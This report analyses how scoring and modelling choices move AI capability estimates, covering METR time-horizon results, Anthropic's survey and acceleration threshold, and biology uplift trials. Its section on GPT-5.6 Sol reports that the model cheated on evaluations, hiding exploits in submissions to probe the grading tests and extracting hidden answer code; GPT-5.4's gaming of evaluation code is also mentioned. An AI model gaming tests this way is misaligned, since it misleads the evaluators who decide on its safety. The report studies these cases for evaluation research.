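| All six runs of one sixteen-hour task | 28 hours |
| All six runs of one sixteen-hour task and one four-hour task | 24 hours |
| All six runs of two sixteen-hour tasks | None, because the curve is flat at 80% |

Recoding one long task more than doubles the horizon. Recoding a second removes any sign that the model does worse on longer tasks, so the curve never falls to 50%. An estimate can therefore jump far beyond the longest task in the suite.

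In the fourth row, the model passes more tasks than in the third row but gets a shorter horizon. The extra pass on a short task makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The same thing happens in METR's real data. When Barry (2026), in the METR research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, recoded every run by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A lenient grader can only raise a plain count of passes, but can raise or lower a time horizon, depending on which tasks the leniency affects.

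### The three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent program.

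METR's standard rule is to code cheating as failure. It also reported what happened under two other rules.

| Coding of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Pass | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the runs was not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

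METR nevertheless said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

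The trend is good evidence against the highest figure, 270 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than five months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching 270 would have required four and a half doublings, or about one a month. The trend is much weaker evidence for choosing between, say, 11 hours and 25. Relying on the trend also means assuming that the new model is roughly on it, which is partly what an evaluation is meant to test. The benchmark scores also came from the company whose model was being tested.

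So the score changed by a factor of about 24 or more, but METR's judgement about the threshold did not change. METR did not base that judgement on the time horizon, and it named no horizon at which the threshold would be met. Its view was also an outside opinion, since OpenAI makes the formal determination. There is no evidence in this case that coding the runs differently would have changed that determination.

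The rule for scoring cheating might have changed the decision under a numerical threshold. If a company had set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it when cheating counted as failure and above it under either of the other rules.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

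### What follows for a single run

The three results do not show that one run was pivotal. METR recoded all the runs with detected cheating together and did not report how many there were or how many tasks they came from. Most of the change could come from a few runs on the longest tasks, or from dozens of runs.

In the invented suite, recoding one of a task's six runs moves the horizon by about an hour, and recoding all six moves it by 16 hours. In real suites, a single run probably has a small effect too, because each task has several runs. But a ruling on whether a trick is allowed applies to every run that used it, and models tend to repeat themselves. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

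METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs with the codes held fixed, so the intervals don't account for such rulings. Both of the other estimates are well outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours.

Reviewers can also misjudge individual runs. All three results depend on the same detection process, so a cheating run that nobody flagged counts as a pass in each of them. Even 11.3 hours could be too high if the missed runs were on long tasks, though it could be too low if reviewers mistook a clever, permitted shortcut for cheating.

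The same problem had appeared in a milder form with an earlier model. METR's preliminary estimate for GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours under its standard rules and 13 hours when exploits counted as successes, according to Smith's AI-generated news report, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. If those figures are right, the choice of how to score cheating roughly doubled the result for GPT-5.4 and made the result unusable for a later model in the same series.

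### Other choices that move the estimate

Time horizons were already sensitive to choices unrelated to cheating. Barry tested several of these choices in March 2026, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the upper limit of the task suite. He had reason to test them because METR had just corrected a modelling mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

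The largest drop came from leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' results moved by 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every run of three of these tasks, while its predecessor had passed between none and half of its runs on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores were legitimate. Using the full suite and using only the private tasks are therefore both defensible.

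Human completion times are also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, notes that METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them would make the tasks look longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counted them in a reanalysis published on November 29, and horizons rose by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

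| Choice | Models | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating coded as a pass, not a fail | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 24 times as long, or more |
| Cheating runs discarded, not failed | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 6 times as long |
| Exploits counted as passes | GPT-5.4 | 2.3 times as long |
| Systematic error in human times | All | Up to 2.3 times as long or as short |
| Failed human attempts counted | All | 28–47% longer |
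| Public tasks left out | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter |
| A different success curve | Recent models | Up to 35% shorter |
| Correction for random error in human times | Frontier models | About 30% shorter, but very uncertain |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | Recent models | 10–15% shorter |

Barry concluded that reasonable modelling choices generally kept a result inside its original confidence interval. This is partly because the intervals are so wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The treatment of cheating moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate outside even a wide interval like that.

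The shape of the difficulty curve matters less for the strongest models than for some with short horizons. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

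The long-run trend is more reliable than any of these estimates. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, and Kwa regards the slope of the trend as the important result, not the exact horizon of a particular model. That is reassuring for forecasters, but a company deciding about one model needs that model's horizon, which is the least certain figure.

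### Whether cheating should count as failure

The best reason to code cheating as failure is that human completion times are only meaningful for tasks done within the rules. If a model passes a 20-hour task by reading the answer in hidden source code, a person allowed to do the same might have needed ten minutes. Crediting the model with a 20-hour task compares its shortcut with a person's full solution. The figure of more than 270 hours mostly reflects this mismatch, so it is not a plausible upper estimate of how much software work GPT-5.6 Sol could do within the rules.

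Counting cheating as failure also keeps a model's score comparable with those of earlier models that METR scored under the same rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under that rule, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

A run that ends in cheating may be poor evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly. Scoring it as a failure assumes that the model could not, so if two models are equally able, the one more inclined to cheat on long tasks gets a shorter time horizon. METR believes that the evaluation's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. Rewording a task could therefore change the estimated capability without changing the model's real ability. For a company trying to rule out a dangerous capability, scoring cheating as failure errs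 in the unsafe direction because it can underestimate what the model can do.

Reading the transcripts can recover some of the lost information. If a model worked on a problem for hours and got stuck before looking for the answer, that is some evidence that it could not solve the problem, but there is almost none if it went for the loophole in its first few steps. Both runs receive the same code under METR's standard rule.

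The right code also depends on the threshold. Breaking into the part of a system that holds the answers takes hacking skill, so an evaluator assessing cyber capability should record it, as with the unplanned zero-day flaws that Astra used in its V8 test. For automated AI research, the same behaviour shows skill with software, but an automated researcher that fakes its results would not speed up research much.

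On balance, scoring these runs as failures is the better default for a published time horizon, because people can interpret the result. But if a model cheats often, the result is a poor basis for reassurance, because 11.3 hours is then closer to a rough minimum than to a best estimate. The more useful next step is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again, which may take several rounds if the model keeps finding new ones.

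### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published new capability measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper concentrates on public models and on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. More long tasks should reduce each one's influence, but they will not necessarily make the scale more trustworthy, because METR has to estimate how long people would need for them. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will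 keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the present range.

METR also added open-ended tasks that people score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Meanwhile, progress on automatically scored tasks remained exponential. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by MIT Technology Review, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

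These tasks are harder to game in the way GPT-5.6 Sol did, because a design for an evaluation has no hidden test suite to extract. But a pass now depends on what a METR researcher considers useful. When every design fails, a single more generous verdict would change the result from "none" to "some". That would hardly move an average, but it could change how people read the result. A model can also try to impress a human scorer without doing good work, which is harder to define as cheating than reading a hidden answer.

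## Staff surveys and the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic turned to the judgement of its own researchers when its tests of autonomous work no longer distinguished between strong models. Its February 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually well documented because METR obtained the questions and wrote two versions of a review. The argument then was about what a few employees had meant by their answers. By November, it was about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, and how close to a doubling the increase had to be to count as one.

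### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then sent direct messages to employees whose answers implied a higher risk, asking them to clarify. According to the company, the five "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also said it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous in future. Its Risk Report then presented the result as unanimous, stating that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

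Anthropic disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR still considered the summary inaccurate and proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

This disagreement is the main difference between METR's two reviews. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. The updated review assumes that Anthropic would correct the sentence and restore the word "modest", which it had left out when describing the improvements to scaffolding. METR recommends the original. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the reviews, but it allowed both and redacted nothing.

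### How serious METR considered the faults

METR rated each issue by its effect on the conclusion. Minor issues are very unlikely to change it, significant issues add meaningful uncertainty without changing it, and critical issues probably would change it. METR found no critical issues.

| METR's criticism | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every probability from 0% to 50% | Significant |
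| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| The summary counted a missing answer as a "no" (original review only) | Significant |
| Anthropic did not consider that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk | Minor |
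| The title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The Risk Report omitted "modest" (original review only) | Minor |

The coarse scale matters most to a company trying to rule out a capability. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, each would have ticked "unlikely" and the survey would have looked unanimous. Yet a company that considers a missed danger nine times as harmful as a false alarm should act once the chance reaches 10%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

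METR's doubts about calibration come from its own experiments on programmers' productivity. In one of them, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR was especially sceptical that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools.

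The survey's framing was less of a concern. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the AI Safety Level at stake, so everyone who answered knew what a high answer could lead to. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to stating the survey's purpose, but thought the title and the table might bias people towards low answers.

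METR rated the selective follow-up as minor partly because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The rating may be too lenient. If Anthropic is right that several of the five had a different threshold in mind, the question was easy to misread, and some of the other eleven may have misread it too. For example, if three employees mistakenly answered too high and three too low, contacting only those with high answers would correct the first three mistakes and leave the other three, so the final count would understate what the staff believe. Asking all 16 the same follow-up question would have avoided this with little extra work.

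A larger sample would have helped somewhat. Even if the fifteen who answered were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their unanimous answer would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 18% of all the researchers disagreeing. But more respondents would not have fixed the coarse scale or the one-sided follow-up.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. Anthropic had privately shared other material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. METR also relied substantially on its own test results and on the public having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The correction changed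 the description of a survey and weakened one argument, but METR's conclusion rested on other evidence.

### Whether one answer was pivotal

An answer can be pivotal only if some rule turns the answers into a decision. METR examined the survey closely in its reviews but mentioned no rule for how many employees would have needed to choose a higher answer for the model to reach the threshold. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was "one of our main inputs", so even a fixed count might not have determined the decision.

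The effect of the unresolved answer depends on the missing rule. The table shows the survey's outcome under three invented rules, each counting any answer other than "unlikely" as a vote that the model meets the threshold.

| Treatment of the five answers | Votes | If one vote is enough | If a quarter is enough | If it takes a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answers stand | 5 of 16 | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
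| Four change after follow-up, the unresolved one stands | 1 of 16 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Four change after follow-up, the unresolved one drops out | 0 of 15 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The unresolved answer affects the result only under the first rule. Under the second, the follow-up as a whole changes the result, but the unresolved answer does not. Under a majority rule, neither changes it. Without a rule, nobody can tell which column describes Anthropic's decision.

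The first rule is the most cautious, but it would make follow-up almost unavoidable. If each of 16 people had a 5% chance of mistakenly giving a high answer, the chance of at least one mistake would be 56%. Anthropic therefore had good reason to check high answers. It is harder to defend checking only high answers and then describing an answer it never obtained as a "no".

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

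METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking acceleration, which is an objection to the question the survey asked. If a model ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people still decided what to study, research would not be fully automated, but it could progress much faster. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher therefore provides little direct evidence about the pace of research, which Anthropic's threshold has concerned since the company clarified it in April.

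Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version of the threshold in force since July. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of improvement in overall capabilities that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

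The pace of AI progress is a different quantity from productivity. Cotra, who works at METR, treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and researchers' improvements to its software. If each normally accounts for half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If software accounts for two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

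Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of the boost to software progress, or four to nine times. The boost to labour has to keep growing as the easier discoveries run out, and Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic staff have informally put the figure at about twelve.

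In the same model, if AI doubles researchers' productivity, software progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two) and overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The February wording, which could mean doubling either productivity or the pace of progress, therefore covered two thresholds that were far apart. Cotra stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and the equal weighting is a simplifying assumption. Even with rough estimates, the choice between productivity and pace matters far more than how Anthropic coded one employee's answer.

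It also makes staff surveys hard to use. An employee who reports working twelve times as fast may be right, may be badly calibrated, as METR fears, or may be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps. In each case, evaluators would need a model like Cotra's to convert the employee's figure into the pace of the whole company.

### Anthropic's finding and METR's reply

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering its models up to July 15. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic publicly concluded that AI assistance made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) also reported.

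The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

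METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These views are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

METR and Anthropic also disagree less than it appears. If there was a 40% chance that the models had crossed the threshold, it would be correct to say both that they probably had not, as Anthropic did, and that they plausibly had, as METR did. Both organisations had seen the same figure of 1.97, but they differed over whether a company should report its best guess or acknowledge that it cannot rule out a crossing. OpenAI did the latter with Astra in August.

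By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is not a formal determination that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's review changed how outsiders interpreted Anthropic's evidence, but nothing published alongside the review shows that Anthropic changed its determination.

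### Measuring the pace

Alongside its review, METR published a broader study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

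METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
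|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Lowest result under other analysis choices | 1.1 times |
| Highest result under other analysis choices | 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Estimate before METR added the latest internal models | About 1.7 times |

The threshold of two falls within both the statistical interval and the range of estimates produced by different analysis choices, so a small change in method could move the estimate across it. Like the extremes of a multiverse analysis, that range does not show how plausible each choice is.

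Including models from all developers lowers the estimate considerably. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two explanations for this, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first would cast doubt on Anthropic's own trend, and the second on the comparison with other developers.

Including unreleased models raises the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz says the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier system card for a Haiku model and rose to 1.9 because internal models were newly included. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least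 1.5.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. The August Risk Report describes an internal system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead of earlier models on AECI, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the general skills that AECI measures. If so, a broad capability index may understate a model's usefulness for AI research, the activity that the threshold concerns.

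### The meaning of "sustained" and "attributable"

In Cotra's paraphrase, "sustained" describes the old rate of progress, which must double to meet the threshold. Anthropic therefore has to decide how long a fast period must last to count as sustained. Suppose an index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI contributed much, but by 12 points a year during the best six months, and now rises by 19. The acceleration is 1.9 times if the baseline is the average, and 1.6 times if six months is long enough to count. METR's main estimate uses a baseline of more than a year and a half, which could include a faster period.

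The baseline period's end date also affects the result. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by mid-2025, a baseline that runs to October includes some of the speedup it is meant to exclude. That would inflate the baseline rate and make the measured acceleration too low.

The threshold might also require the new pace to last. METR had about a year of data on faster progress by October, but only about nine months of it came before July 15, the date of the models in the Risk Report. Under Cotra's paraphrase, an expected doubling can be enough, so Anthropic could go from "may imminently meet" the threshold to having met it by becoming more confident in a forecast, without measuring anything new.

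"Attributable" is open to even more interpretation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the acceleration due to AI may have lasted less time than the overall acceleration.

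The wording matters because the threshold could require AI alone to double the pace of progress, or only require that AI plausibly explains most of an overall doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the same 80% share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI alone to double the pace. Under the weaker requirement, 80% is clearly enough, so overall progress would only have to be twice as fast.

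| Reading of the threshold | Pace needed | METR's estimate of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress roughly doubles, mostly because of AI | About 2 | Arguably crossed |
| Overall progress at least doubles, mostly because of AI | 2 | Just below |
| AI's contribution alone doubles progress | 2.25 | Below |

Cotra, who did not work on METR's study or see the redacted material, reads the policy in roughly the first way and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The second reading is the most literal, but it makes the finding depend on a difference of a tenth of a unit, although the statistical interval is 1.3 units wide. The third is hard to reconcile with Cotra's paraphrase, in which the doubling applies to overall progress and AI need only be a plausible cause of it.

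Anthropic could resolve most of this by specifying the baseline dates, the index and the share that must be due to AI. A precise definition might still fail to capture the danger it was meant to identify, and Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even then, because a commitment has to hold even when it seems not to apply.

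### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because most of the relevant evidence is secret. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

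The redactions affect the judgement about attribution most. Cotra notes that the redacted passages include METR's reasons for believing that AI causes most of the continuing acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they also include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers can therefore examine part of the case that progress is faster, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

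Anthropic's stated reason is credible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR's disclosure also gives outsiders more information than Anthropic's public report alone. Publishing everything might not have ended the disagreement, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. But while the evidence is hidden, nobody can check whether a third group of experts would interpret it the same way.

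### An experiment in place of a survey

Experiments that compare people working with and without AI could avoid relying on employees' sense of their own speed or on inferences from a company's history, but they have become difficult to run. Becker and colleagues began a new trial in August 2025 and came to distrust its results, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who expected the most help from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make its benefit look smaller. Lower pay also affected who took part, and it was hard to measure how much time developers spent on work when they ran several AI agents at once.

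For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant spent eight hours of active work making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR measured the script's running time, so the result did not depend on a grader's opinion of the work or an employee's opinion of the model.

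This figure is close to the estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, but it compares two models with each other, so it does not include any benefit Opus 4.6 already provided over working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear goal, and does not measure how well a model helps researchers choose what to study. Even if all research work went 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, overall progress would be only about 20% faster under Cotra's model.

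## Expert grading and human trials in biology

METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 had an outcome that a computer's clock could measure. Biology evaluations seldom have such an outcome, because nobody should carry out the dangerous task itself. Researchers instead test a close substitute, such as laboratory work with harmless materials or a written plan that experts grade.

Such tests are usually uplift trials. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs these trials, quotes a paper led by RAND, which defines them as studies that measure how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo, typically by randomised trial. The organisers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The control group, which works without a model, normally still has internet access.

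### Graded plans and critical failures

How much a grader has to judge depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Five of the eight are multiple-choice and can be marked with an answer key. Laboratory work also needs little judgement if an instrument measures the product, but it takes weeks. A researcher who co-authored a large laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A written plan takes a day or two and can cover the whole route to a weapon, but a grader has to judge whether it would work.

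Graders usually give marks for each part of a plan and add them up. They may also record critical failures, any one of which can fail the whole plan regardless of its total. Adding marks suits a test of knowledge, where each correct answer is worth something by itself, but the steps of a production process depend on one another.

Besides letting a grader's occasional false alarms add up over many steps, the veto treats every potentially fatal error as final. But a person following a flawed plan might notice the problem, ask for help and try again, so whether an error is fatal depends on who is following the plan.

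### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial in a real laboratory avoided most of these difficulties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involve no dangerous virus. A random draw gave 77 of them access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

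Instruments measured most of the outcomes, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). This result is far from depending on one item. If the internet group's results stayed the same, nine more people in the AI group would have had to complete all three tasks for the difference to be statistically significant by the trial's own test. But the result is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only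 about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the success cutoff for one core task to a fifth of its original value. Participants had received too little of a starting material for the original cutoff to be realistic, and the new one matched what the staff could achieve. The researchers did not yet know which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen the new cutoff to favour one group.

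The choice of which participants to count changed whether a secondary result was significant. Among all participants, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended enough sessions, 80% and 63% succeeded, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). An independent committee of three, also blind to the groups, decided who qualified. Hong and colleagues had specified the full group as the main analysis and reported both results.

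The pooled results from all five tasks suggest that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

### Who had chosen correctly?

One of those steps was requesting the correct materials for molecular cloning, a task in which participants had to choose components from a stock list and join them together. It was the only task on which the AI group did worse, with 12 successes out of 77 compared with 14 out of 76. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones, according to the original coding.

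On its own, that figure suggests that nearly everyone knew what to use but most of them then failed at the lab work. This fits the view that the need for tacit knowledge, skill acquired only through practice, protects against misuse by novices even when a model gives good advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records for SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and RAND. They found that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct, and the participants' notebooks showed that many had then used the wrong ones. When the team recoded the item by what each person used in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had used the right components with the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

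| Coding of the AI group | People who could have succeeded | People who did | Success rate at the hands-on step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested the correct components | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Used the correct components in the last attempt | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| Also used the correct method | 29 | 12 | 41% |

The original coding accurately recorded requests, since someone who asks for the right components along with several wrong ones has still requested the correct materials. But the request doesn't show that they knew which components to use.

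The 41% is an upper figure, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge when they say the rate "could be as high as" that. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with the right components. Coding the last attempt also affects the rate, because participants could try as often as they liked. Someone who used the right components, failed at the hands-on step and then switched to the wrong components counts only as having chosen wrongly. Coding each person's best choice instead would probably give a rate somewhere between 21% and 41%.

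The recoding did not change whether anyone succeeded or failed, so the trial's overall result stood. But wrong advice from the models now accounts for many of the failures that the original coding seemed to attribute to a lack of practical skill. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for this task, so the new coding gave more weight to an explanation already in the original paper.

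The explanation affects forecasts of how much better models would help. Suppose a better model had led all 60 people to the right components and method. At a success rate of 21%, about 13 would have succeeded, hardly more than the 12 who did. At 41%, about 25 would have succeeded, or nearly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and think that future trials could find more uplift. Anyone relying on the original coding would expect better models to make little difference at this stage.

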